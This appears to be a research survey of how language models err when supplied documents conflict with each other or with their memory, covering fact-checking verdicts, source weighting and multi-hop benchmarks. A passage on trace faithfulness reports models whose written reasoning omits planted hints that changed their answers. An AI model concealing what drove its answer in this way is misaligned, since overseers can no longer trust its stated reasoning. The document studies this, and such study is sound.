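# Error analysis of language-model reasoning under ambiguous or conflicting evidence

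## Conflicting evidence, ambiguity and error analysis: the basic terms

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use such models to answer factual questions, often giving them search results or other documents to draw on. Those documents can contradict each other or what the model learned in training, and sometimes the question has more than one reasonable reading. Error analysis is the study of what goes wrong in these cases. Researchers collect a model's bad answers, sort them by type and count them, hoping to learn why they happen and how to fix them. Most of this work concerns two tasks: answering questions that need facts from several documents, and checking claims against evidence.

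### How a model answers from documents

Training stores many facts in a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call these facts parametric knowledge, or the model's memory. For example, a model given the words "The capital of Hungary is" will very probably add "Budapest" without consulting a document. This knowledge can become outdated. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of Argentina's men's football team, who were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model whose training ended before that match still stores Argentina as the champion.

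Retrieval-augmented generation is a common remedy. A search component looks through the web or another collection for the passages that best match the user's question. The system adds those passages to the model's input alongside the question, and the model writes an answer. Everything in that input counts as context, including the user's words and the earlier conversation. Adding context does not change the model's weights, so the model now has Spain in its context but still has Argentina in its memory.

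### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), divides conflicts into three kinds, and later papers still use this division.

A context-memory conflict is a contradiction between the supplied text and the model's parametric knowledge, as in the football case. Experimenters often use a simpler version, opening the prompt with "The capital of Poland is London" and then asking for the capital of Poland. Xu and colleagues trace such conflicts to the passage of time and to misinformation. The model should usually follow the context when the world has changed and resist it when somebody has planted a falsehood.

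Whether a conflict exists depends on the model. When Fouilhé and colleagues asked models who wrote certain books, the smaller models recalled essentially none of the authors, even when no misleading text was present. A document that names a false author contradicts nothing in such a model's memory. An experimenter who doesn't check what the model recalls without the document will mistake ignorance for trust in the document.

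An inter-context conflict is a contradiction between two or more supplied texts, for instance because one of them is out of date. It need not involve the model's memory. Some researchers divide these conflicts into narrower types. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026), for example, has six.

In an intra-memory conflict, the model's own knowledge is inconsistent, so it gives different answers to the same question when the phrasing changes. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes this mainly to contradictions in the training data, and mentions only two notable earlier studies of it. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, separates static facts from temporal facts, which change over the years, and disputable facts, which depend on viewpoint. Training data probably contains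 several versions of temporal and disputable facts, so these are likely to be more prone to intra-memory conflict.

Augenstein also reports that knowledge conflicts are rare in the text that real searches retrieve and that synthetic datasets exaggerate their effects. Much of the experimental evidence comes from synthetic conflicts, so it is better evidence of how models respond to conflicts than of how often conflicts occur.

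### Conflict, ambiguity and missing evidence

Suppose a user asks a model when the Alder Bridge (an invented bridge) opened.

- Conflict: two documents describe the same opening, and one has the year 1931 while the other has 1934. At least one of them is wrong.
- Ambiguity: the town has a road bridge and a railway bridge of that name, one from 1931 and the other from 1934. Both years are correct, and the question doesn't settle which bridge the user means.
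- Missing evidence: the documents cover the bridge's length and its builder but contain no opening date.

A model that answers only "1931" makes a different mistake in each case. Under conflict it leaves out the disagreement, under ambiguity it omits a correct answer, and with no evidence it either guesses or relies on memory without telling the user. The first two mistakes are easy to confuse because the same two years appear in the context in both cases. To tell them apart, one has to work out whether the documents are about the same bridge.

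Researchers do not all distinguish ambiguity from conflict in the same way. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* classifies ambiguity as one of six types of conflict. The two can be kept separate because an ambiguous question can have several correct answers, whereas two contradictory reports of one event cannot both be right.

### Multi-hop questions

A multi-hop question requires a reader to combine facts from several documents. In each hop, the reader takes a fact from one document and uses it in the next step. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) paid crowd workers to write roughly 113,000 question-answer pairs, mostly multi-hop, based on Wikipedia paragraphs. The dataset became a standard test.

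One of their questions asks for the former band of the member of the rock band Mother Love Bone who died just before the release of the album "Apple". According to the paragraph on Mother Love Bone, the singer Andrew Wood died days before the scheduled release. A second paragraph, on an album called "Return to Olympus", identifies Wood as the lead singer of Malfunkshun, which is the answer, and adds that he was later in Mother Love Bone. Yang and colleagues call Wood the bridge entity, the name that links the two documents.

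If a third document wrongly names the guitarist as the member who died, a model that accepts it will look for the guitarist's earlier band. It may carry out that second step correctly and still give the wrong answer, a pattern called error propagation. Models also sometimes reach the right answer without doing every step. The paragraph on "Return to Olympus" mentions Wood's death and Mother Love Bone, so a model could guess "Malfunkshun" from it alone and never make the first hop. The crowd workers therefore also marked the sentences a reader needs for each answer, and researchers can check whether a model picked out the same ones.

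### Fact-checking and its four verdicts

In fact-checking, the model receives a claim, finds or receives evidence, and returns a verdict. The gold label is the verdict that a dataset treats as correct. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) presents a dataset of 4,568 real claims fact-checked by 50 organisations, with four possible verdicts.

The verdict is "supported" if the evidence backs the claim, "refuted" if the evidence contradicts it, and "not enough evidence" if the evidence leaves it open. For example, the dataset includes the claim that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was the country's first nationwide curfew since independence. No record of an earlier one turned up, but one might exist offline, so the annotator should not choose "supported" or "refuted".

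The fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", covers both claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but misleading. For example, "Alice has never lost an election" gets this verdict if Alice has only run unopposed. Small changes in wording can change the verdict. If Alice supports industrial subsidies today but used to oppose them, the claim that she "is a strong supporter" gets the fourth verdict, while the claim that she has "always been" one is refuted.

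This fourth verdict matters most for conflicting evidence, but it is awkward to work with. It is the gold label for only 6.3% of the dataset's test claims, so a system that never returned it would lose at most about six points of accuracy on the verdicts. Its definition also varies. The human graders in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) had a one-line version that requires both supporting and refuting evidence, so it is unclear whether the example of Alice's unopposed elections would qualify. Other datasets have only three verdicts. When *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) applies a four-verdict system to them, it converts "conflicting evidence" into "not enough information", which makes disagreement between sources indistinguishable from missing evidence.

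### Reasoning traces and the two senses of faithfulness

Many models write out steps before they answer. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and developers train reasoning models specifically to produce long traces. Traces appeal to people studying errors because they seem to show which step failed. Whether they actually do is a question of faithfulness, a term with two meanings in this literature. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) presents both meanings.

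Source faithfulness means that the output reports what the source contains or discloses any departure from it. Trace faithfulness means that the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. A model can have either without the other. Suppose the only document gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened. If the model answers "1931" from memory but its trace credits the document, the answer is faithful to the source and the trace is unfaithful. If the trace openly rejects the document in favour of a remembered 1934 and the final answer is just "1934", the trace may be faithful, but someone who reads only the answer will not learn that the source gives a different year. The second case is an example of unfaithful resolution, which means settling a conflict in a way that the sources do not justify or the answer does not disclose.

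Trace faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can directly observe how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that a fluent, persuasive explanation is little proof of faithfulness, and that researchers have to rely on indirect tests whose assumptions differ. In one test, the experimenter cuts the trace short or inserts a mistake and checks whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably wasn't depending on the trace.

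A second test plants a hint in the question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as an answer that the user seems to favour. When the hint changed a model's answer, the trace acknowledged it between 39.7% of the time for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. In a keyword search, the acknowledgement rate was about 87.5% in the reasoning text but only 28.6% in the answer text. The test detects only whether the model omits the planted hint, so a low score is more informative than a high one, which does not show that the rest of the trace is faithful.

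### What an error analysis does

Song, Han and Goodman (2026) survey the wider subject in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*. They define a failure as a response that departs significantly from the expected logic, relevance or factual correctness, and they classify failures by type of reasoning and type of failure. The reasoning can be embodied (dealing with the physical world), informal (everyday intuitive judgement) or formal (logic, mathematics, code). Fundamental failures come from how the models are built and appear across many tasks, application-specific failures belong to a particular domain, and robustness failures appear when a trivial change to the input changes the result. They class two tendencies that matter when evidence conflicts as fundamental failures of informal reasoning that also cause robustness problems. These are favouring information that fits what came before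 and giving extra weight to early inputs.

That scheme describes a whole field, but repairing a particular system requires finer categories. The procedure for getting them is roughly the same everywhere. Researchers run the system on questions with gold labels and collect the failures. They then define a set of categories, called a failure taxonomy, label each failure, count the labels, and compare the counts between systems or conditions. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to multi-hop failures, and *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* separates retrieval errors from errors in search control and errors in judgement.

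Two invented systems show the purpose. Each answers 100 questions and gets 60 right.

| Why the answer was wrong | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| The search missed the document needed | 28 | 5 |
| The answer hid a conflict between documents | 4 | 27 |
| The model carried a wrong name into the second hop | 5 | 3 |
| Other | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 40 | 40 |

On accuracy there is nothing to choose between them. But a perfect search engine could lift System A to as much as 88, and System B only to 65. System B needs training or instructions that make it report disagreement. (These are ceilings. A question that gets the right document may then fail for some other reason.)

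Error analysis depends on labels. Human labelling is slow and expensive, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model given written criteria for grading or labelling another model's output. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early result in which strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat, but warns that a judge can be consistent without agreeing with people.

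A raw percentage like that is hard to interpret, because labellers who merely guess will still agree some of the time. McHugh, writing on rater reliability in medicine, credits this point to the statistician Jacob Cohen, whose kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each sort 100 failures into "hid a conflict" and "something else". Each uses the first label 80 times and the second 20 times, and they agree on 80 failures. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would both have chosen "hid a conflict" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and "something else" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), for a total chance agreement of 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, so 80% agreement is fairly weak here. If each person had used each label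 50 times, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues had a second set of annotators re-annotate 100 of their claims. Agreement on the verdicts was 0.619 on a variant of kappa that assumes chance would spread the labels evenly, and 0.503 on Fleiss' kappa, which uses the actual, uneven distribution of labels. The second group also wrote their own questions and looked for their own answers, so some of the disagreement may come from finding different evidence rather than from reading the same evidence differently.

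## What a correct answer looks like when the evidence disagrees

Researchers need a standard for correct answers before they can mark an answer wrong. A gold label is usually enough when the documents agree. When the documents conflict, it may be a mistake to ask for a single year or name. Researchers have proposed several standards for these cases, and the same answer is sometimes correct under one and wrong under another.

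### The kind of conflict decides the response

One approach bases the correct response on why the evidence disagrees. For *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (2025), Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues collected 458 queries along with web pages from Google Search, and annotators sorted each case into one of five categories. Each category has an expected behaviour, modelled on what a person would normally do.

| Category | Example query | What the answer should do |
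|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without adding doubt or other views |
| Complementary information | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers, without presenting them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | Describe the disagreement and summarise each side neutrally |
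| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Give the latest figure, with older ones optional |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of Prison Break come out? | Ignore the inaccurate source |

Complementary information and conflicting opinions can look alike. The annotators told them apart by asking whether one person could plausibly agree with all the documents. Someone can believe that buses are faster in one city and cars in another, but can't easily believe both that fasting treats diabetes and that people with diabetes should avoid it. Short extracts make this harder to judge. The search snippets for "When did Toyota first come?" included the dates 1933, 1937 and 1955, which look contradictory, but the full articles show that they refer to different events in the company's history.

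The standard covers how an answer treats its sources as well as which facts it contains. In the Prison Break case, one page gives the correct premiere date, 4 April 2017, and another gives 30 May, when the season ended. An answer that reports both dates includes the right one, but Cattan and colleagues count it as a failure because it tries to reconcile a correct source with a mistaken one. When they told models the type of disagreement in advance, adherence to the expected behaviour rose by an average of 24 points, so much of the difficulty seems to be recognising that type. The annotators found only five cases of misinformation, too few to conclude much about it.

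*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* describes six types of conflict. Misinformation, temporal and inferential conflicts have one right answer, while perspective, ambiguity and granularity conflicts call for a balanced summary. In a granularity conflict, the answers are compatible but differ in their level of detail, as when one diagnosis names a syndrome and another names the specific infection causing it. Granularity and ambiguity conflicts cover much of what Cattan and colleagues call complementary information, and perspective conflicts correspond to what they call conflicting opinions.

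The two schemes treat time differently. Cattan and colleagues count the most recent information as correct, while a temporal question in the newer dataset can name a year, and the correct answer is whatever was true that year. One item asks which university a researcher attended in 2030. One text places him at Cleveland State University in the early 2000s, and another, dated December 2038, celebrates his 14 years at Macquarie University. He therefore arrived at Macquarie in about 2024, so Macquarie is the correct answer. If the question had named 2003, the older text would have given the correct answer. A conflict counts as temporal if every document was true at its own date, and as misinformation if some were never true.

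Inferential conflicts, which appear only when a reader combines several statements, have no counterpart in the five-category scheme. In one example, the question is whether Miroslav Venhoda, a Czech choral conductor, loved music. The evidence includes statements that some musicians love music, that people who write instructional books on music are often enthusiasts, and that a scholar of liturgical chant may have religious or historical motives instead. The gold label is "Uncertain", which the instructions reserve for evidence that leads to conflicting conclusions. But none of these statements proves or disproves that Venhoda loved music, so one could equally call this missing evidence.

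This dataset scores how balanced a summary is by estimating how much each document contributed to it, using Shapley values (a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors), and then measuring how unequal the shares are. A score of 0 means equal shares, and 1 means one document supplied everything. This measure makes sense for political viewpoints, but it assumes the documents deserve equal weight. If two of three documents are copies of each other, equal shares give the copied view two-thirds of the credit.

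### Reasoning from contradictory premises

In classical logic, a contradiction proves every statement whatsoever. Suppose one document has 1931 as the opening year of the Alder Bridge, the invented bridge from the previous section, and another has 1934, which implies that it did not open in 1931. Then:

1. The bridge opened in 1931. (From the first document.)
2. The bridge opened in 1931 or the moon is hollow. (From line 1, because "A or B" is true whenever A is.)
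3. The moon is hollow. (From line 2 and the second document, which rules out 1931.)

In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. Logicians call this explosion, and it is a practical problem for any program that draws conclusions from stored information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* points out that databases often contain contradictions because their contents come from several sources, and that no technique is certain to remove them all.

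The simplest way to handle contradictory evidence is to stop reasoning. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, 2025) tests models under the convention that if the premises contain any contradiction, the correct answer to every question about them is "False". Given "if A then B", "A" and "not B", a model that concludes B is marked wrong, even though B follows from the first two premises. This convention makes scoring easy, but it is crude. If documents disagreed about the year a bridge opened but agreed that it is 200 metres long, the correct answer to "Is it 200 metres long?" would still be "False". The label also becomes ambiguous, because "False" usually means that the evidence contradicts a claim, but here it can also mean that the model should stop reasoning.

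Another remedy is to reason from consistent subsets of the premises. Take it as given that a bridge opens only once. The largest sets of statements that avoid contradiction are then "1931, 200 metres" and "1934, 200 metres". *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025) describes three ways to draw answers from such sets:

- Possible answers follow from at least one set. Both years qualify, and so does the length.
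- Plausible answers follow from every set. These include the length and also "the bridge opened before 1935", which is true on either date.
- The surest answers follow from the statements that all the sets share. Only the length is left.

A careful writer would probably write that the bridge opened in the early 1930s but that the sources differ on the year. If the writer stopped at the conflict instead, the reader would get neither this information nor the bridge's length.

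The remaining option is a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every statement. Using such a logic doesn't require believing that contradictions are true. A simple version has three truth values: true, false and both. Suppose "the bridge opened in 1931" is both, and "the moon is hollow" is just false. Then the claim about the bridge and its denial are each at least partly true, but the claim about the moon isn't, so it doesn't follow from them.

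The same logic also invalidates modus ponens, the rule that leads from "A" and "if A then B" to B. If A is both true and false and B is only false, "if A then B" is also both true and false, so the rule would lead from acceptable premises to a false conclusion. Multi-hop answers depend heavily on inferences of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes related logics that restore the rule by defining "if" differently.

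*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen et al., 2025) connects a paraconsistent reasoner to a language model. For each basic statement, the reasoner queries the model separately on whether it can verify the statement and whether it can refute it. The four possible results (only verified, only refuted, both, neither) correspond closely to the four fact-checking verdicts in AVeriTeC, apart from cherry-picking. A single true-or-false question could not distinguish conflicting evidence from missing evidence.

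### Weighing the sources

Logic can show what follows from a set of documents, but it can't show which of two conflicting dates is more likely. Suppose a bridge opened in either 1931 or 1934, and the two years are equally likely before we consult any sources. Three independent sources are each right 80% of the time. Two give 1931 and one gives 1934.

- If 1931 is correct, the chance of this pattern is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128.
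- If 1934 is correct, it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032.

The odds are therefore 0.128 to 0.032, or 4 to 1 in favour of 1931, which is a probability of 80%. Suppose instead that the second source copied the first. It would have agreed whether the first was right or wrong, so it adds no evidence. The chance of the pattern is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 if 1931 is correct and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if 1934 is. The odds are now even, although two of the three documents still have 1931.

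Real sources often fall between full independence and exact copying, for instance when two newspapers rewrite the same press release and each adds a little checking. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) works out exact answers for such cases, using artificial problems with a yes-or-no fact, two sources and three reports from each source. Each report is right 65% of the time. When three reports from one source agree, they count as three independent reports if their errors are independent, 1.70 if the correlation between the reports' correctness is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and 1 if they are exact copies.

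Telling a model to count each source once is a common remedy for double counting, but it is strictly correct only for exact copies. When errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction almost perfectly, but their probabilities moved further from the correct ones (by 0.044 in mean squared distance). The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when errors were independent, though it helped when the reports were copies. Checking only whether the models followed the instruction would have missed these effects on accuracy.

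The two-year example also hides an assumption about how sources go wrong. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give the general formula for a reader who follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities. A source that proposes an answer changes the log-odds of that answer against a given rival by

log(r / (1 − r)) − log(e)

where r is how often the source is right and e is the chance that it would make this particular mistake if it were wrong and the rival were true. With only two possible years, e is 1 and an 80% source multiplies the odds by 4. If wrong sources scatter evenly over four wrong years, e is 1/4 and each source multiplies the odds by 16, so a two-to-one split gives odds of 16 to 1. Agreement on a popular misconception is worth much less, because many wrong sources would repeat it.

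The starting odds matter too. If a model's training gave it good reason to favour 1934 by 4 to 1 before it read the sources, three independent sources split two to one for 1931 would only bring it to even odds. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, use this to argue against fixed rules such as "always trust the context". If a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 0, always following the context scores an average of 0.8 where the context is right 90% of the time, but −0.8 where it is right 10% of the time. A system can do better in the second setting if it takes into account how reliable its documents usually are.

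With that scoring, a model should give its best answer only if that answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. It should answer "1931" when the three sources are independent and decline to answer when two of them are copies. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold rises to 90%, and odds of 4 to 1 (80%) are too low.

### Errors along a chain

A multi-hop question requires several such judgements in a row. If a model gets each of four hops right 90% of the time and the hops are independent, it gets all four right with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If the sources conflict at one hop, this falls to 58% when that hop depends on the independent sources, with odds of 4 to 1, and to 36% when it depends on the copied sources. In the second case the model should decline to commit, even though the other three hops are fairly reliable.

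Errors at different hops are not independent when they share a cause. One misleading document may affect two hops, or the model may confuse two people with the same name throughout. Errors then cluster in the same chains, leaving more chains fully correct than independence would predict. If each of four hops is right 90% of the time, the share of fully correct chains can range from 60%, when no chain contains more than one error, to 90%, when all the errors fall in the same chains.

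It also matters how the 90% was measured. A test of a single hop usually supplies the correct name from the previous hop. Multiplying the rates is exact if each one is the success rate when all earlier hops are correct, but a rate measured on short, isolated questions may not hold at the end of a long chain. A model can also get the answer right without a correct chain. In the earlier HotpotQA example, it could guess "Malfunkshun" without making the first hop, so an accuracy above 66% wouldn't prove that its success rate on individual hops was above 90%.

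### Reporting the source, the truth or the disagreement

Researchers disagree about what a model should tell the user, even when it has weighed the evidence perfectly. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues argue in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) that in tasks such as summarisation, a model should report what the source contains, even if it is false. For example, a program that extracts information from clinical notes should preserve the symptoms a patient reported even when they conflict with medical knowledge. By their standard, a model fails if it changes "confirmed" to "claims", or if it gives a partial summary followed by a "however" and a correction. It may add a separate, explicit disclaimer to a complete summary.

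Pham Van and Tran instead score answers against real-world facts. Their opening example is a search engine that advised people in 2024 to put glue in pizza sauce. The advice was faithful to its source, a joke in a forum thread, but useless for making pizza.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model should disclose the conflict. It considers a user who unknowingly supplies a document containing an error, and asks six questions about the response: whether the model attempts the task, whether it flags the contested information, whether it offers an alternative if it refuses, and, if it complies, whether it corrects the claim, distinguishes what comes from the document from what comes from the model, and gives the reader a way to check. A response that silently corrects the error gets the fact right but fails to flag the problem.

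Suppose a user asks for a summary of a document that lists the opening year as 1931, but the model correctly believes it was 1934.

| Output | Report the source | Report the truth | Report the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1931." | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| "The bridge opened in 1934." | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| "The document gives 1931 as the opening year. Separate note: this appears to be an error for 1934." | Right | Right | Right |

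The last output is the best default when there is room for it, because the reader gets the source's content and the correction and can tell them apart. But a database field may hold only one year, and if a search returns ten pages with a few errors among them, mentioning every error would make the answer hard to find. In cases of misinformation, Cattan and colleagues expect the model to disregard the inaccurate source. Luo and colleagues expect a model to flag conflicts more readily as the stakes rise. It therefore seems reasonable for a model to leave out a mistaken premiere date without comment, but if it corrects a wrong dose while drafting a hospital leaflet, it should tell the person who supplied the dose.

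## Experiments that set supplied text against the model's memory

Researchers can study context-memory conflict by putting a false statement in a document and checking which answer the model gives. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the answer in a passage with another name of the same type. One altered passage had the United States declaring war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still named Germany as the enemy. They concluded that models rely too much on memory. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, had ChatGPT write new passages supporting the false answer, and models readily accepted them. At the time, these results suggested that models resist clumsy edits but accept fluent text.

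Longpre and colleagues measured resistance with the memorization ratio. If a model gives the original answer in a share p_o of cases and the substitute in a share p_s, the ratio is

p_o / (p_o + p_s)

For questions like those in training, the rate at which models answered from memory instead of the supplied passage rose from under 15% in a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% in one with 11 billion. The rate was also higher in models trained on less relevant passages, which were less useful for answering questions. Adding altered passages to the training data cut the rate from 27.1% to 1.9% on one test set, so the reliance on memory came largely from training.

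The ratio leaves out every answer that matches neither option. For example, one altered passage claimed that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", and the model answered "the oiled bird". *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio can also mean the model never knew the answer. Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, but a model can find the answer in the passage without already knowing it.

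Xie and colleagues checked more carefully what each model remembered. They asked it for an answer and supporting background without any documents, then gave it that background and asked again. If the answer changed, they dropped the question, which removed between 0.7% and 16.6% of cases depending on the model and dataset. They also tried the older substitution method on the same models. It produced sentences like "Washington D.C. London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", which still point to the original answer. The models mostly kept their remembered answers when given these sentences, but not when given fluent passages that supported a different answer.

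The result changed when the models saw passages on both sides. On questions about Wikipedia entities, GPT-4 had a memorization ratio of 8.9% when given two passages against its remembered answer. The ratio was 65.4% with one passage on each side, and 50.3% with one in favour and two against. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but that may be too harsh, because two equally reliable passages on opposite sides cancel out and leave a reader's prior belief unchanged. That belief may not deserve much weight, though, since GPT-4 answered only 50.8% of these questions correctly from memory. The effect of order is harder to defend. Llama2-7B's ratio was 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came second.

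### TRACK: using a supplied fact in a chain of reasoning

In most of these experiments, the question was about the disputed fact itself. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can use a supplied fact as one step in solving a larger problem. Its benchmark, TRACK, has 500 multi-hop questions built from Wikidata (the database behind Wikipedia), 500 programming tasks and 500 mathematics problems. The supplied facts are true, and the model's memory is supposed to be outdated or wrong.

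In the probing stage, the researchers break each question into the facts needed to answer it. Answering "Where was the spouse of the current UK Prime Minister born?" requires the Prime Minister's name, the spouse's name and the birthplace. The researchers ask the model about each fact ten times, and an LLM judge compares the responses with the correct answer. A fact counts as known if the correct answer is the most frequent response, and as missing otherwise.

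In the injection stage, the model answers the full question with and without its missing facts. The researchers can also supply the missing facts for 10, 100 or 500 questions together, so that the model has to find the few it needs. They use three scores:

- Answer Pass: the final answer is correct.
- Full Knowledge Entailment: the written reasoning supports every required fact, according to an LLM judge.
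- Holistic Pass: both of these hold.

The table shows Holistic Pass percentages for four of the models when the researchers simply added the facts to the prompt. The B in a model's name stands for billions of parameters.

| Model | Wikipedia questions, no facts | With its missing facts | With facts for 500 questions | Code, without and with facts | Mathematics, without and with facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
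| Llama-3.2 11B | 12.5 | 13.1 | 14.2 | 18.7, 18.1 | 34.8, 33.4 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 4.5 | 83.6 | 22.2 | 17.4, 18.3 | 48.3, 49.2 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 10.3 | 77.7 | 51.5 | 27.2, 27.8 | 68.8, 70.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 35.9, 36.8 | 79.3, 86.4 |

On the Wikipedia questions, supplying the facts greatly improved the performance of the Qwen models and GPT-4.1-mini but barely helped Llama. Size does not explain this difference, because the smallest Qwen model improved far more than a Llama model six times as large. Pooling the facts for 500 questions made the Qwen models perform much worse but did not affect GPT-4.1-mini. On code and mathematics, most changes were within the margin of error.

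Fine-tuning, which trains the facts into the model's weights, raised Qwen-3 1.7B's score on the Wikipedia questions only from 4.5% to 4.8%. With the same facts in the prompt, the model scored 83.6%.

### Direct and propagated failures

Feng and colleagues also examined individual facts. They count the first required fact that the model's reasoning does not support as a direct failure, and every later unsupported fact in the same chain as error propagation. Across the three domains, 7.9–14.6% of facts were direct failures and 7.6–32.2% were propagated errors. They describe this as a cascade in which one mistake leads to the others.

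These counts don't establish that, although it would fit the earlier calculation of how errors compound over several hops. Suppose a model omits each of four required facts 20% of the time, and no omission affects another. At least one omission occurs in 59% of chains (1 − 0.8⁴), so direct failures, at one per failed chain, make up about 15% of all facts. The remaining omissions, about 5% of all facts, count as propagated even though no omission caused another.

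The top of the reported range is well above 5%, so failures cluster. They would also cluster if some questions were harder, or if some models rarely completed a chain, which the published figures would hide because they average over models. To test whether errors cascade, one could correct the first wrong fact partway through the reasoning and check whether the later steps recover.

A model can reach the right answer through a wrong step. Feng and colleagues give the example of a model that uses a former president instead of the current one and still names the right birthplace for the president's spouse, because both presidents' spouses were born there. When given the facts it was missing, Llama-3.2 11B answered 34.0% of the Wikipedia questions correctly, but its reasoning supported every required fact only 13.2% of the time. Such coincidences may explain some of that gap. Steps the model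 left out may also contribute, since the score treats a missing fact and a contradicted one alike.

The opposite failure, in which a model uses the supplied facts properly but still gets the task wrong, is common in programming. Given the facts it lacked, the reasoning model o4-mini used all the required functions properly in 77.0% of tasks, but only 40.6% of its programs both did so and worked.

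### How far TRACK supports its conclusions

In the main results, the largest changes from supplying updated facts are gains of 48 to 79 points. When the researchers simply added a question's missing facts to the prompt, the biggest fall in Holistic Pass was 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. The abstract's statement that supplying updated facts "can worsen performance" compared with supplying none therefore poorly reflects the main results.

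Other methods lowered scores more. MeLLo, which splits a question into sub-questions and retrieves a fact for each, lowered Qwen-3 8B's mathematics score from 68.8% to 49.5%. When Qwen-3 1.7B was given the facts and allowed to think at length, its share of correct answers rose from 57.6% to 75.6%, but its written steps supported fewer of the listed facts and its mathematics score fell from 49.2% to 7.1%.

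The abstract also states that supplying more updated facts worsens performance. But the extra facts belong to other questions, so the experiment mainly measures how much irrelevant facts distract the model. With the facts for 500 questions in its prompt, Qwen-3 1.7B still scored 22.2%, compared with 4.5% when given none. Its score fell below 4.5%, to 1.4%, only when it also used extended thinking.

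A deeper problem is that TRACK may not measure conflict at all. On the Wikipedia questions, the probing prompt requires the model to make an educated guess and always name something. A model that gives ten different wrong names has no settled belief, but TRACK treats it the same as one that gives the same outdated name ten times. TRACK has no equivalent of Xie and colleagues' check that a belief is firm. Many of the Wikipedia facts probably date from after the models' training, so much of the rise from 4.5% to 83.6% may come from filling gaps in the models' knowledge, which doesn't require them to give up any belief.

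The prompt supplies the facts and tells the model to update its knowledge if the two conflict. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can reason from facts it was told to accept, and offers little evidence about which source it would rely on without that instruction.

The full-set results understate the benefit of supplying facts, because the researchers kept questions on which a model had no missing facts so that every model faced the same test. GPT-4.1-mini lacked a fact on only 221 of the 500 mathematics problems. On those, the supplied facts raised its score from 69.3% to 86.4%, a gain of 17 points, compared with 7 on the full set. Qwen-3 1.7B gained nothing on mathematics even when scored only on problems where it lacked a fact (43.5% without the facts and 43.3% with them), so the inclusion of the other problems doesn't fully explain the weak mathematics results.

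### The three-regime account

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that earlier studies seem to disagree because they put models in different situations. The account distinguishes three of these, which it calls regimes, and predicts what matters most in each:

- Single-source updating: the model sees one document, and nothing brings up its own answer. The quality of the document matters most.
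- Competitive integration: the model's own answer and a conflicting document are both in front of it. What matters most is how well the model knows the fact.
- Task-appropriate selection: the instructions name the source to use. The instructions matter most.

The tests used 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works, split equally into three groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Each document was one confident false sentence, such as a statement that the wrong person directed a film. To make the model's earlier answer compete with the document, Jeripity Venkata put that answer into the conversation as the model's previous turn, then presented the false sentence as a new source that disagreed. In a separate test on 100 questions, the model was told to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

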